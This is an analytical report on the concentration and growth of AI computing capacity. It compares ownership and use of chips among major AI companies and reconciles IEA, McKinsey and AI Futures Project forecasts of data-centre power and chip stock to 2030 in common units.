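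By mid-2026 SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100e. Anthropic's original lease covered about 0.5 million of these and Google's covered 0.28 million, leaving about 0.6 million for SpaceX's own models, roughly what they used at the end of 2025. SpaceX has added chips since then, so its current use is probably higher. Its share of ownership rose quickly during 2026, but its share of use probably grew much more slowly.

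Anthropic's lease has also expanded. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*, Anthropic's 10 November filing gives a ceiling of $120.5 billion for agreements that run into 2029. The filing puts payments at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December.

The boundary between owner and user is also becoming less clear. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, with about 1 GW due in 2026. Epoch AI estimates this at roughly 600,000 chips, or about 1.4 million H100e, more than all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* describes another arrangement, Anthropic Direct, in which the company leases chips and places them in data centres that others run for it. Conversely, Microsoft rents capacity from neo-clouds and rents it on to its own customers,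 so a chip's owner, landlord and user can be three different companies.

### How a user's share grows

A user's share of world compute rises when its compute grows faster than the world's:

*share after t years = share today × (user's annual growth ÷ world's annual growth)^t*

In May Epoch AI gave an illustration in which two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples. The ratio is 4 ÷ 3, or 1.33. Solving for time gives

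*years = ln(later share ÷ share today) ÷ ln(user's growth ÷ world's growth)*

so the share doubles in 2.4 years and reaches 80% in 4.8. The result is sensitive to small differences in growth:

| Annual growth of OpenAI and Anthropic | Annual growth of the world | Years from 20% to 40% | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9x | 3.1x | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 4x | 3x | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4x | 2.6x | 1.6 | 3.2 |
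| 3x | 2.6x | 4.8 | 9.7 |

The top row is roughly what happened in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies' compute grew from about 0.6 million to 2.9 million H100e, while the world's running capacity, allowing for a one-quarter lag, grew from about 5 million to 16 million. Their share therefore rose from about 12% to 18% in a year. The 2024 estimate is rough because Anthropic's part of it comes from reported spending.

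This can't go on for long, because the share would pass 100% after 5.6 years. The strain would appear sooner. If the two companies have a share *s* and grow 4x while the world grows 3x, everyone else's compute grows by a factor of

*(3 − 4s) ÷ (1 − s)*

When the two companies use 20% of capacity, the capacity available to everyone else still grows 2.75x a year. When they use 50%, it grows 2x a year. At two-thirds, which the two companies would reach after 4.2 years, it stops growing, and beyond that the others would have to give up chips they already use.

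Some owners would be unlikely to rent their compute to OpenAI or Anthropic. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned about 5% of the world's compute, Meta owned about 12%, and the half of Google's fleet outside its cloud business made up another 12%. If those groups kept their compute and their shares stayed the same, about 70% would be left for everyone else, including all other cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic could exceed 70% only by renting from those owners or by buying a larger share of new production themselves.

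Once the two companies dominate the market, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's, so growing faster would require the whole industry to speed up. Epoch AI does not expect AI progress to stop at that point, since chips keep improving and developers can keep training models with a fixed supply. It also says the two might never dominate the market, because demand for open models may be surging, DeepMind is still competitive, and Meta is spending heavily to catch up.

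### Projected shares for 2027

In the April 2025 AI Futures forecast, Dean projected shares for both owners and users and chose OpenAI as the leading company for illustration.

| Owner | End of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 13% | 18% |
| Google | 21% | 18% |
| Amazon | about 16% | 18% |
| Meta | 12% | 9% |
| xAI | 2% | 9% |
| The leading AI company | 0% | 6% |
| Rest of the United States | 18% | 9% |
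| Four largest Chinese internet companies | 9% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 9% | 5% |

(The 2024 figure for Amazon is what remains after adding up the others.)

| User | End of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Google, advanced AI | 6% | 16% |
| Meta, advanced AI | 4% | 6% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| China, advanced AI | 2% | 12% |
| Rest of the United States | 23% | 11% |
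| Rest of the world | 18% | 11% |

The forecast is slightly inconsistent about xAI. In it, xAI uses all the compute it owns, but has a 9% share as an owner and a 12% share as a user. The 9% is probably right, because the users' shares, including the other work of Google, Meta and China, then add up to about 100%.

In these tables, use becomes much more concentrated while ownership barely changes. OpenAI and Anthropic's share of use rises from 9% to 31%, and the four largest owners' share of capacity goes from 62% to 63%. The two companies had 18% at the end of 2025 and would reach 31% two years later if their capacity grew about 1.3 times as fast as the world's, which is nearly the ratio in Epoch AI's illustration.

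OpenAI's plans are consistent with its part of the projection. The company internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, and chips' speed per watt keeps growing about 1.35x a year, OpenAI would have about 20 million H100e. The world would have about 107 million H100e running if chip sales keep growing 2.5x a year, so OpenAI's share would be about 19%. A company's internal forecast is weak evidence of what it will achieve, particularly when it has to persuade others to build the capacity.

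The smaller users would still gain compute, although Dean describes them as crowded out. American users outside the named companies would go from about 2 million H100e (23% of 8.5 million) to 11 million (11% of 100 million).

### Regional shares for 2031

Europe 2031's default scenario gives the United States a little under 70% of the world's AI compute capacity in 2031, measured in gigawatts, China 15%, Europe about 5% and the rest of the world 11%. Europe 2031 built the European figure from a database of existing and announced sites, which reach almost 21 GW, and treated the American share as the remainder.

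Europe's share rises to 8% in 2028 and then falls back. Part of the fall may come from counting only announced projects. Europe 2031 acknowledges that this leaves out projects not yet announced, but suggests that cancelled projects may offset them.

In the alternative ending, Europe reaches 15% by gaining about nine percentage points from the United States, one and a half from China and a small amount from the rest of the world. If worldwide capacity is 370 GW, Europe would need about 56 GW instead of 21. At the IEA's $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, the extra 35 GW would cost $1.4 trillion to $1.75 trillion, and most of it would have to open in 2030 and 2031.

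Regional and company shares also measure different things. A data centre that Microsoft builds in France adds to Europe's share in this forecast but to an American company's share in Epoch AI's data. The alternative relies partly on attracting American AI companies, so it would shift the location of compute more than its ownership. Europe 2031 argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that has a large share of the world's compute. That argument is stronger for chips that European companies own than for foreign-owned chips in Europe.

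### Concentration in a shortage or a rapid expansion

In a shortage, the companies that signed contracts earliest get the chips. The hyperscalers are well placed because they account for over half of Nvidia's data centre revenue and also have their own chips. AI developers have made large commitments too. Anthropic's November filing disclosed about $900.9 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Smaller users who rent by the hour have no such contracts, so they are the first to face higher prices or sold-out clouds.

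According to Epoch AI, Nvidia invests in neo-clouds to keep a few powerful buyers from dominating its market. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia's growth came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers. National AI projects outside the United States provided 15% of its data centre revenue in 2025.

Faster production lowers the leaders' share if their own growth stays the same. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute in 2026, to 11.7 million H100e:

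| Growth in chips sold in 2026 | World capacity running at the end of 2026 | Share of OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 38 million H100e | 31% |
| 2.5x | 41 million H100e | 28% |
| 3x | 46 million H100e | 26% |

In the fastest case, the leaders would keep their 28% share only if they took 28% of the extra chips. They would probably take at least that much while they are short of compute and investors are willing to fund them. In a rapid expansion, I expect use to concentrate further for a year or two, and smaller users to gain share once the leaders run short of money or power.

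### Concentration if demand slows

A slowdown would do the most harm to owners that borrowed to build capacity for a few tenants. In the first quarter of 2026, two customers provided 65% of CoreWeave's revenue, and Epoch AI is almost certain that they were Microsoft and OpenAI. CoreWeave planned to invest $30 billion to $35 billion in 2026, six or seven times its 2025 revenue. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, up from $11 billion in 2024, and its largest cloud customer is OpenAI. Oracle has some protection because it leases its data centre buildings and pays nothing for them until they are ready. But most of its spending goes on chips and other equipment, which lose value much faster than buildings.

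SpaceX is also exposed to the loss of one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. That customer provided 34.5% of the whole company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. In the same quarter, SpaceX's AI division invested $16.4 billion and made an operating profit of $431 million. Anthropic's agreements become cancellable in January and March 2027, with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic cancelled them as early as possible, at $3.1 billion a month it would pay at most $22 billion from December to the end of June, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion ceiling.

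Musk says Anthropic is extremely likely to keep renting and will most likely want another 10 GW. Anthropic has announced no such agreement, and Musk has an obvious interest in the claim. Either side can also cancel, so in a shortage SpaceX could take the chips back for its own models.

Long contracts move the risk from the owner to the user. CoreWeave's tenants mostly have top credit ratings and would have to keep paying through a slump, but an AI developer with falling revenue might not be able to. Anthropic raised about $81 billion, or about 9% of its commitments, when it sold shares to the public in November, so it needs years of rapid revenue growth to meet the rest.

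In a slump, hyperscalers would probably own a larger share of compute and the leading developers would use a smaller share. Hyperscalers with strong cash flow could buy chips cheaply from failing neo-clouds. If chip sales stayed at 33 million H100e a year from 2027, about 78 million would be running by the end of that year. OpenAI and Anthropic's share of use would then drop from 28% to 15% if they kept only the compute they had, and low rents would open the rest to smaller users. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and it would be wrong if the hyperscalers, which now borrow too, also had to cut back.

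### Whether efficiency helps smaller users

Efficiency gains make it cheaper for everyone to reach a given level of ability, including small developers who only want to match last year's leading model. By this argument, they weaken the advantage of owning a large fleet of chips.

The opposing argument is that an efficiency gain multiplies whatever compute a company already has. A developer with a million chips can use the same improvement to train a better model, and customers have tended to move to better models as prices fell. Large companies also pay less for hardware. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that an hour on Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less than an hour on a comparable Nvidia chip, before counting a cloud company's markup.

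The effect on shares depends on whose use responds more to price. Take the earlier formula, in which a threefold gain changes compute by a factor of 3^(ε−1), and suppose that the leaders start with 20%:

| Elasticity of the leaders' customers | Elasticity of everyone else | Leaders' share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 43% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 8% |

Nobody has separately measured how sensitive the leaders' customers and other customers are to price. The large response to OpenAI's price cuts in the summer of 2026 suggests that the leaders' customers are at least as sensitive as others, though part of that response was customers switching from rivals. The heaviest new use also comes from agents, which benefit most from the strongest models. Efficiency will therefore probably spread access to capable AI much more widely than it spreads compute. That would change during any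 period when small open models were good enough for most agent work, because any cloud company could then serve the demand.

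## Published scenarios in common units

A company's share of compute depends on the world total, and published forecasts of that total for 2030 differ by a factor of nearly three. They also come in different units. The IEA forecasts electricity in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, the consultancy McKinsey uses gigawatts and dollars, and the AI Futures Project uses gigawatts and H100 equivalents (H100e). Converting them to common units removes some of the disagreement, but a large part remains.

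### The IEA's four cases

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of its April 2025 report on energy and AI, estimates that data centres of all kinds used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. In its central projection, the Base Case, they use about 945 TWh in 2030. Electricity use by servers with AI chips grows 30% a year, compared with 9% for ordinary servers. The United States and China account for nearly 80% of the total increase.

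Three sensitivity cases then change some of the assumptions:

| Case | What changes from the Base Case | Electricity use in 2035 | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, stronger supply chains, more flexible siting and powering of data centres | Over 1,700 TWh | 4.4% |
| Base | Nothing | About 1,200 TWh | About 3% |
| High Efficiency | Faster efficiency gains in software, chips and buildings | About 970 TWh | 2.6% |
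| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption, local bottlenecks, tight supply chains | About 700 TWh | Under 2% |

The 2035 Base Case figure is derived from the IEA's statement that Lift-Off is about 45% higher. Lift-Off relaxes the limits on both demand and supply, so the IEA's results do not show how much of the extra 500 TWh comes from each. Higher adoption alone might mostly raise prices and lengthen queues.

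High Efficiency and Headwinds both use less electricity than the Base Case, but their implications for compute differ. In High Efficiency, customers get the same AI services as in the Base Case because the IEA holds demand fixed, with no rebound. If the savings come from better chips, the world could run as many H100e as in the Base Case on less power. If they come from better software, it needs fewer H100e.

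In Headwinds, data centres' electricity use levels off, but the services they deliver keep growing because the equipment improves. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing performance per watt of AI supercomputers had risen 1.34x a year, almost entirely because of more efficient chips. If the efficiency of the whole fleet improved at that pace for five years while power stayed constant, its capacity in H100e would more than quadruple. The real gain would be smaller because owners keep some old chips, but compute could still grow considerably while electricity use stayed flat.

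### The updates of 2026

In April 2026 the IEA slightly raised its projection of data centres' electricity use in 2030, to 950 TWh. Use grew 17% in 2025, to 485 TWh, in line with the agency's projections. The IEA also moved its Lift-Off scenario closer to the Base Case up to 2030 because of bottlenecks. The High Efficiency and Headwinds scenarios stayed largely the same but now separate from the Base Case a little later, because investment is strong and power-hungry uses such as agents are spreading.

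The Stated Policies Scenario in the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, is a little higher, with data centres using 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable. *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian business article, gives the capacity behind this figure. The world has about 120 GW of data centres of all types, nearly 80% of it in China, the European Union and the United States, and could add another 120 GW by the end of the decade. More than three quarters of the addition, about 90 GW, would power AI servers.

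The IEA raised its 2030 projection of data center electricity use by only about 6% in nineteen months, while requests for grid connections in Texas alone rose from 130 GW to more than 470 GW. The projection changed little because it is based on server shipments, which connection requests do not affect. The IEA also says that shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment will persist and "moderate our outlook for data center electricity consumption".

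### McKinsey's three cases

McKinsey's *The cost of compute*, from April 2025, estimates how much capacity companies will need by 2030 and what it will cost. The investment covers AI data centres only:

| McKinsey's case | AI capacity added, 2025–2030 | Investment | Investment per GW added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained demand | 78 GW | $3.7 trillion | $47 billion |
| Middle case | 125 GW | $5.2 trillion | $42 billion |
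| Accelerated demand | 205 GW | $7.9 trillion | $39 billion |

McKinsey describes the differences between its cases in words and gives no numbers for the individual assumptions. In the low case, supply-chain problems, technological disruptions and geopolitical uncertainty hold growth back. In the high case, these barriers ease and growth accelerates strongly. McKinsey's two broader uncertainties are whether companies will get real value from AI and how quickly chips and models will become more efficient.

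McKinsey doesn't expect efficiency to reduce the total much. It cites DeepSeek's report that its V3 model cut training costs about 18-fold and running costs about 36-fold compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o. McKinsey's preliminary analysis is that more experiments and more training would probably offset such gains. That amounts to assuming a rebound of about 100%, while the IEA's High Efficiency case assumes none.

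Investment per gigawatt falls from the low case to the high case, although a faster expansion should push prices up. The three totals fit a straight line almost exactly, with a fixed cost of about $1.1 trillion plus $33 billion for each gigawatt added. The fixed part probably pays for replacing old chips. MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025), a chart note from the Japanese bank, reproduces McKinsey's method, in which owners replace AI chips every four years. McKinsey puts the world's AI capacity at about 45 GW at the end of 2025, and those chips would all need replacing by the end of 2029. McKinsey allots $3.1 trillion of the middle case to chips and computing hardware, or $25 billion per gigawatt added. At that price, replacing the hardware in 45 GW would cost $1.1 trillion.

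Replacement also helps explain why McKinsey's dollar figures are so much higher than the IEA's. McKinsey expects investment of $6.7 trillion in all data centres, including $1.5 trillion for work other than AI. The IEA expects $3.9 trillion from 2026 to 2030, or about $4.5 trillion with 2025 included. Their forecasts of added AI capacity are much closer. McKinsey's *Data center demands* (2025) projects that annual additions will rise from 13 GW in 2025 to 31 GW in 2030. Its additions from 2027 to 2030 come to about 95 GW, compared with the IEA's 90 GW.

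### From terawatt-hours to gigawatts

Capacity is the most power that a data centre can draw, while electricity use depends on what it draws hour by hour. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so

*average load in GW = TWh per year × 1,000 ÷ 8,760*

*installed capacity = average load ÷ load factor*

The load factor is the average load as a share of capacity. The April projection of 950 TWh equals an average load of about 108 GW, or 45% of the 240 GW that the IEA expects by the end of the decade. The November projection of 1,000 TWh gives 48%. According to TRT Haber, AI data centres will use 350 TWh a year more within four years. That is an average load of 40 GW, or 44% of the 90 GW added.

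The load factor can be below one half even when AI companies are short of chips, because operators fill new halls gradually and, the IEA notes, often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. Servers also rarely draw their full rated power, and many ordinary data centres keep spare capacity. Part of the difference is timing, because 240 GW is the capacity at the end of the period and the average during 2030 would be about 220 GW.

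At a 45% load factor, the IEA's cases for 2035 correspond to about 430 GW of data centres in Lift-Off, 300 GW in the Base Case, 250 GW in High Efficiency and 180 GW in Headwinds. These figures are approximate because the load factor could easily change over a decade. If AI companies run their sites closer to full capacity, the same electricity use would need fewer gigawatts.

The IEA's 90 GW covers only additions, so comparing AI capacity in 2030 also requires an estimate of existing capacity. Epoch AI's chip counts imply that about 21 GW was running at the end of 2025. If another 25 million H100e start running during 2026, at a little under 1 kilowatt of facility power each, the total reaches about 45 GW. Adding the IEA's 90 GW gives about 135 GW in 2030. The IEA's April projection that AI-focused data centres will use 465 TWh in 2030 implies slightly less, 118 GW at the same load factor.

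The consultancy Bain's *Technology Report* suggests that the world's computing requirements could reach 200 GW by 2030, with half of that in the United States. Bain derives this figure from the growth of AI but calls it a total for all compute, so it is unclear whether it covers every data centre or only AI. It is below the IEA's 240 GW for all data centres and well above the IEA's 135 GW for AI alone.

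| Forecast | Published figure | AI capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, constrained demand | 78 GW added from 2025 | 109 GW |
| *World Energy Outlook 2026* | About 90 GW added from late 2026 | About 135 GW |
| McKinsey, middle case | 125 GW added from 2025 | 156 GW |
| Bain | 200 GW, possibly all data centres | Up to 200 GW |
| IEA Lift-Off, April 2025 | Electricity use triples from 2024 to 2030 | About 210 GW |
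| McKinsey, accelerated demand | 205 GW added from 2025 | 236 GW |
| AI Futures Project update | 300 GW in total | 300 GW |

The Lift-Off figure comes from tripling 415 TWh, converting the result to capacity at a 45% load factor and subtracting about 105 GW for ordinary data centres. McKinsey's totals start from about 31 GW at the end of 2024. This is high, since McKinsey's 45 GW for the end of 2025 is twice what Epoch AI's counts imply was running. McKinsey estimates demand, and it probably counts more kinds of work as AI.

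### The gap between the IEA and the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project forecasts 300 GW of total AI capacity. The IEA forecasts 90 GW of new capacity, which corresponds to a total of 135 GW. The AI Futures Project's total is 2.2 times as large, a difference of 165 GW.

The 300 GW figure is also second-hand. A preview version of the Europe 2031 forecast took it from an update that the AI Futures Project planned to publish with a scenario called *AI 2030*, then fitted an S-shaped growth curve to extend the forecast to 373 GW in 2031. The final version of Europe 2031 still described the AI Futures work as forthcoming. The best available guides to the basis for the figure are therefore Dean's model from April 2025, which led to 435 GW in 2030, and the growth rates in Europe 2031.

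The 300 GW of AI data centres in the AI Futures forecast for 2030 would use about 1,180 TWh a year at a 45% load factor. Adding the 485 TWh or so that the IEA's April projection gives for all other data centres in 2030 brings the total to almost 1,700 TWh. The IEA's highest case reaches roughly that level in 2035.

**Starting stock.** Europe 2031 puts AI capacity at 30 GW at the start of 2026, growing about 2.2x to 66 GW by the end of the year. Epoch AI's counts suggest that about 45 GW will be running by then. This difference accounts for about 20 GW of the 165 GW gap if both forecasts add the same number of gigawatts after 2026. It would matter more if a forecaster applied the same growth rates to the lower starting point, because capacity would then be about a third lower in every later year.

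Forecasts based on chip production count chips when they leave the factory, while the IEA counts working data centres. The stock would be growing only about 1.25x a year by 2030, so an installation lag of one or two quarters would account for 5 to 10% of 300 GW, or 15 to 30 GW. The gap could be wider if the forecasts refer to different dates. At Europe 2031's growth rates, capacity reaches 300 GW at about the start of 2030 and 375 GW at the end of that year. If the AI Futures figure is for the start of the year, the difference from the IEA at the same date is about 240 GW.

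The remaining 115 to 130 GW comes from different rates of annual additions from 2027 onwards. The IEA's 90 GW over four years is about 22 GW a year, slightly less than the roughly 24 GW that started running in 2026, so it implies that annual additions stop growing now. On Europe 2031's growth path, the world adds about 60 GW in 2027 and about 90 GW in 2029, which is as much as the IEA expects over all four years.

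Dean's model and Europe 2031 base their forecasts mainly on how many chips factories can make. The IEA also considers whether data centres can get power, and it is more pessimistic about chip supply. It thinks memory makers can make enough memory for 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Once cooling and electrical losses are included, those servers would fill only about 31 GW of data centre capacity, half of what Europe 2031's path needs in 2027.

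Grid limits are tighter still if the capacity is concentrated in one country. According to Europe 2031, the AI Futures Project expects the United States to hold 84% of AI compute at the end of the decade. That share of 300 GW is about 250 GW, almost three times the highest hourly demand ever recorded in Texas. At a 45% load factor, these sites would use about 990 TWh a year, more than twice the roughly 425 TWh that the IEA expected all American data centres to use in 2030. Europe 2031 rejects the 84% figure, partly because developers have announced more than 23 GW of projects in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, India and Brazil. Spreading the capacity across more grids makes the total more achievable, but even a 70% share would leave 210 GW in the United States.

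A production forecast assumes that someone will pay for every chip the factories can make. Going from 45 GW to 300 GW by 2030 would cost $10 trillion to $13 trillion at the IEA's $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. Over four years, that is about $2.5 trillion to $3.2 trillion a year, three to four times the investment the IEA expects. AI revenue would have to grow extremely fast to justify that spending. The IEA's shipment data already reflect what the industry expects customers to order, so its forecast starts from slower growth in demand.

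Developers' plans offer one check on these demand assumptions. Converge Digest's *OpenAI targets 30GW AI compute buildout by 2030* reports that OpenAI is aiming for about 30 GW by 2030 and has already identified more than 8 GW of the 10 GW it committed to in January 2025. If OpenAI reaches 30 GW and still uses roughly 11% of the world's running compute, as it did at the end of 2025, the world total would be about 270 GW, close to the AI Futures figure. If its share rises to the 20% that Dean projected for 2027, the total would be only 150 GW, close to the IEA's. The plan is therefore consistent with either forecast, and OpenAI may not carry it out.

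The IEA's 135 GW looks too low to be the most likely outcome. It requires additions to stop growing just as ASML, TSMC and the memory makers are expanding, and many of their new fabs will open before 2030. The 300 GW figure looks too high, mainly because of finance and grid connections. It would also need about twice as much memory in 2027 as the IEA thinks makers can supply. Around 200 GW, near Lift-Off, requires additions to grow but not to quadruple.

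### An illustrative path to the end of 2028

Small differences in annual growth produce large differences in the compute stock within three years. To illustrate this, the table starts from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and multiplies the whole stock by a fixed factor each year. The results are not forecasts. The 2.25x row uses Dean's rate from April 2025.

| Growth a year | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | Facility power, end of 2028 |
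|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 30 million H100e | 45 million | 68 million | About 57 GW |
| 2.25x | 45 million H100e | 101 million | 228 million | About 150 GW |
| 3x | 60 million H100e | 180 million | 540 million | About 320 GW |

The power column starts from 27 GW for the chips sold by the end of 2025 and adds the power of each year's new chips. Chips sold in 2025 need about 1.2 kilowatts of facility power per H100e. If performance per watt rises 1.34x a year, as in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, this falls to 0.9 kilowatts for chips sold in 2026, 0.67 for those sold in 2027 and 0.5 for those sold in 2028.

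The fastest path ends with eight times as many H100e as the slowest but needs less than six times as much power, because more of its chips are recent and efficient. The power needed per H100e therefore depends on the growth path as well as the date. A single figure for kilowatts per H100e would overstate the power needed in a fast expansion and understate it in a slow one.

Neither the 3x path nor the 1.5x path looks like a realistic forecast. On the 3x path, the world adds about 180 GW of facility power in 2028. By Patel's estimate of 3.5 EUV lithography machines per gigawatt of IT load, that would take about 500 machines working only on AI, roughly as many as the world will have. On the 1.5x path, makers sell 10 million H100e in 2026, fewer than the 13 million they sold in 2025. The 2.25x path would need a little over a third of the world's EUV time in 2028, which is more than Enverus expects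 AI to get.

Faster software efficiency changes nothing in this table, because it leaves a chip's peak speed alone and raises only the number of tokens that the chip delivers:

*service capacity = H100e × tokens per second that each H100e delivers*

Suppose, for illustration, that better software triples the tokens per H100e every year, so that after three years each chip delivers 27 times as many. On the 1.5x path, where the chip stock grows 3.4-fold, service capacity would then be 91 times its 2025 level. On the 2.25x path with unchanged software, it would be 11 times its 2025 level. The 1.5x path would therefore serve eight times as many tokens with less than a third of the chips.

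Software gains can still change how many chips companies order, raising or lowering the H100e count in later years depending on the rebound. Electricity use could respond sooner, because an owner with spare service capacity can leave some chips idle without removing them from the stock.

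## How the forecasts have held up and what would tell the scenarios apart

Nobody can check the forecasts for 2030 yet, but some forecasters also published figures for 2025 and 2026. Dean's AI Futures forecast of April 2025 is the most useful to check because it covers chips, power and spending for every year.

### The AI Futures forecast against the record

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome or latest estimate | Forecast ÷ outcome |
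|---|---|---|---|
| H100e added in 2025 | 11 million | 13 million | 0.85 |
| Installed stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million | 0.9 |
| Leading developer's average compute in 2025 | 1 million H100e | 0.9–1.1 million | About 1 |
| AI data centre power, end of 2025 | 15 GW | 21–30 GW | 0.5–0.7 |
| Installed stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | 42–48 million | 0.8–0.95 |
| AI data centre spending in 2026 | $600 billion | $860 billion–$1 trillion | 0.6–0.7 |

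Counts of the stock around the end of 2025 differ. Epoch AI first published a total of just over 15 million H100e and later one of 20 million, while Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* quotes 17.1 million from Stanford University's AI Index. Dean's forecast of 18 million was 20% above Epoch's first count, 5% above the Stanford figure and 10% below Epoch's later count. The later count is the best comparison, because the first stopped short of the end of the year and the Stanford figure probably comes from an early version of Epoch's database. Dean forecast what factories would produce, so the 12 to 16 million H100e that were running is not a comparable figure.

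The definitions still differ slightly. Dean leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's processing speed, such as Nvidia's H20, Google's TPU v5e and Amazon's first Trainium, while Epoch AI includes them. In Epoch AI's January table, these and similar chips total about 0.7 million H100e by the end of 2024, and they probably totaled about 1 million a year later. With the same definition, the forecast was about 5% too low.

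That accuracy came partly from two errors that offset each other. Dean overestimated the stock at the end of 2024, putting it at 8.5 million H100e when it was a little under 7 million, and underestimated its growth in 2025, expecting 2.1x when it tripled. Much of the overestimate came from 2023. Dean's estimate of Nvidia's sales that year, 1.2 million H100e, was close to the 1.1 million in Epoch's table. But Dean also assumed that other makers, mainly Google, sold another 0.8 million, and Epoch's table has only about 0.2 million for Google. A forecast that gets the level right can still get the growth rate wrong, which matters more for later years.

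Dean's projection for the leading developer has held up best. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, which implies an average of about 1 million during 2025. Dean expected the leading developer to average 4 million in 2026, and OpenAI will average about 3.8 million if its compute quadruples again this year.

According to Epoch AI's latest data, compute capacity grew 2.6x in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Chipmakers had sold about 12 million H100e by mid-2025, which implies about 31 million by mid-2026, 11 million of them in the previous six months. If they sell another 11 million in the second half, the stock will end the year at about 42 million. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, it will reach about 48 million. Dean's 40 million now looks a little low, and the 53 million implied by the stock growing 2.5x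 over 2026 looks a little high.

### Spending and power were further off

Dean expected spending on AI data centres to reach $400 billion in 2025 and $600 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure was about right, since the IEA puts the largest technology companies' capital spending at just over $400 billion, though that covers more than AI.

Dean's 2026 figure was much too low. Goldman Sachs estimates worldwide AI investment at $1.019 trillion, according to Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs pegs global AI investment at $1 trillion in 2026* (2026). Its economists start with the hyperscalers' capital spending, subtract what those companies spent in 2022, assuming that nearly all growth since then has gone into AI, and add investment by private and foreign companies. The total covers more than data centres because the foreign group includes Korean companies, probably memory makers building factories.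 Excluding all public companies based outside the United States leaves about $864 billion, 44% more than Dean expected.

Most of the error comes from cost per chip. Dean's figures imply $24,000 of spending per H100e added in 2026. The $864 billion implies $31,000 to $39,000, depending on chip sales in the second half. Memory and server prices rose during the year, and some of the money pays for buildings that will hold chips delivered in 2027.

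Dean's power forecast was too low for a similar reason. It assumed 1,000 watts of data centre power for each H100 and 1,700 for each B200, while Epoch's rule of doubling chip power gives 1,400 and 2,400. The Stanford figure for late 2025 is 29.6 GW, of which the chips account for 11.8 GW. It probably assumes that every chip sold runs at full power, which would make it an upper bound, but the chips in operation already needed about 21 GW. If there are 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, as Dean forecast, they will need nearly 90 GW instead of the projected 62 GW. Dean's chip forecast was nearly right, but the power forecast would have misled grid planners who relied on it.

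### What forecasters have revised

The IEA's record looks the steadiest, since its 2030 projection for data centres' electricity use hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, and the 17% growth in 2025 was in line with it. But total electricity use is a weak test of an AI forecast, because most of the work data centres do is still ordinary computing. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. The IEA expects their use to triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh, which implies they used about 155 TWh in 2025, about 50 TWh more than in 2024. That means electricity use at all other data centres grew only about 6%. The IEA had expected annual growth of 30% from AI servers and 9% from ordinary ones, so faster growth in AI probably offset slower growth in ordinary computing.

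The AI Futures Project cut its 2030 forecast from 435 GW to about 300 GW, according to an early version of Europe 2031. Compute stock, power and spending were all running ahead of the first forecast at the time, so the record gave no reason for a cut. The revision reflects a changed view of the EUV limit, which Europe 2031 also cites and which has not yet taken effect. The case for the cut has weakened since ASML announced its expansion plans in July 2026. Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence* notes that the planned 30% increase for 2027 also covers immersion machines, the older type that prints a chip's coarser layers.

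Plans for capital spending in 2026 have instead risen. Early in the year, the largest cloud companies planned to spend $715 billion. By August, analysts expected the American hyperscalers to spend $794 billion, about 11% more, though the two figures cover slightly different groups of companies. Some of the increase also reflects higher prices, so it doesn't imply 11% more chips.

Market forecasts that expected the boom to fade have done worst. Omdia (2025) forecast in August 2025 that sales of AI data centre chips would reach $286 billion by 2030 and that growth was probably peaking. Epoch's prices for Nvidia's and Google's chips average about $11,000 per H100e, so sales of 22 to 28 million H100e in 2026 would be worth roughly $240 billion to $310 billion. The market may therefore reach Omdia's 2030 figure four years early. S&P Global (2026) raised its forecast in May after 2025 results beat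 its expectations. It now expects AI infrastructure revenue to grow from $228 billion in 2025 to $868 billion in 2030, with more than half of the growth coming from running models.

### What each method catches and misses

**Extrapolating a trend** captures every cause of growth without the forecaster having to name any. It is therefore hard to beat over a year, but it gives no warning when a cause stops working. It is also sensitive to the starting point. In August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues wrote in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that data centres held about 20 million AI chips, and that the number would double every nine months to about 200 million by the end of 2028. But the 20 million is a count of H100e in March, and doubling every nine months from then gives about 255 million.

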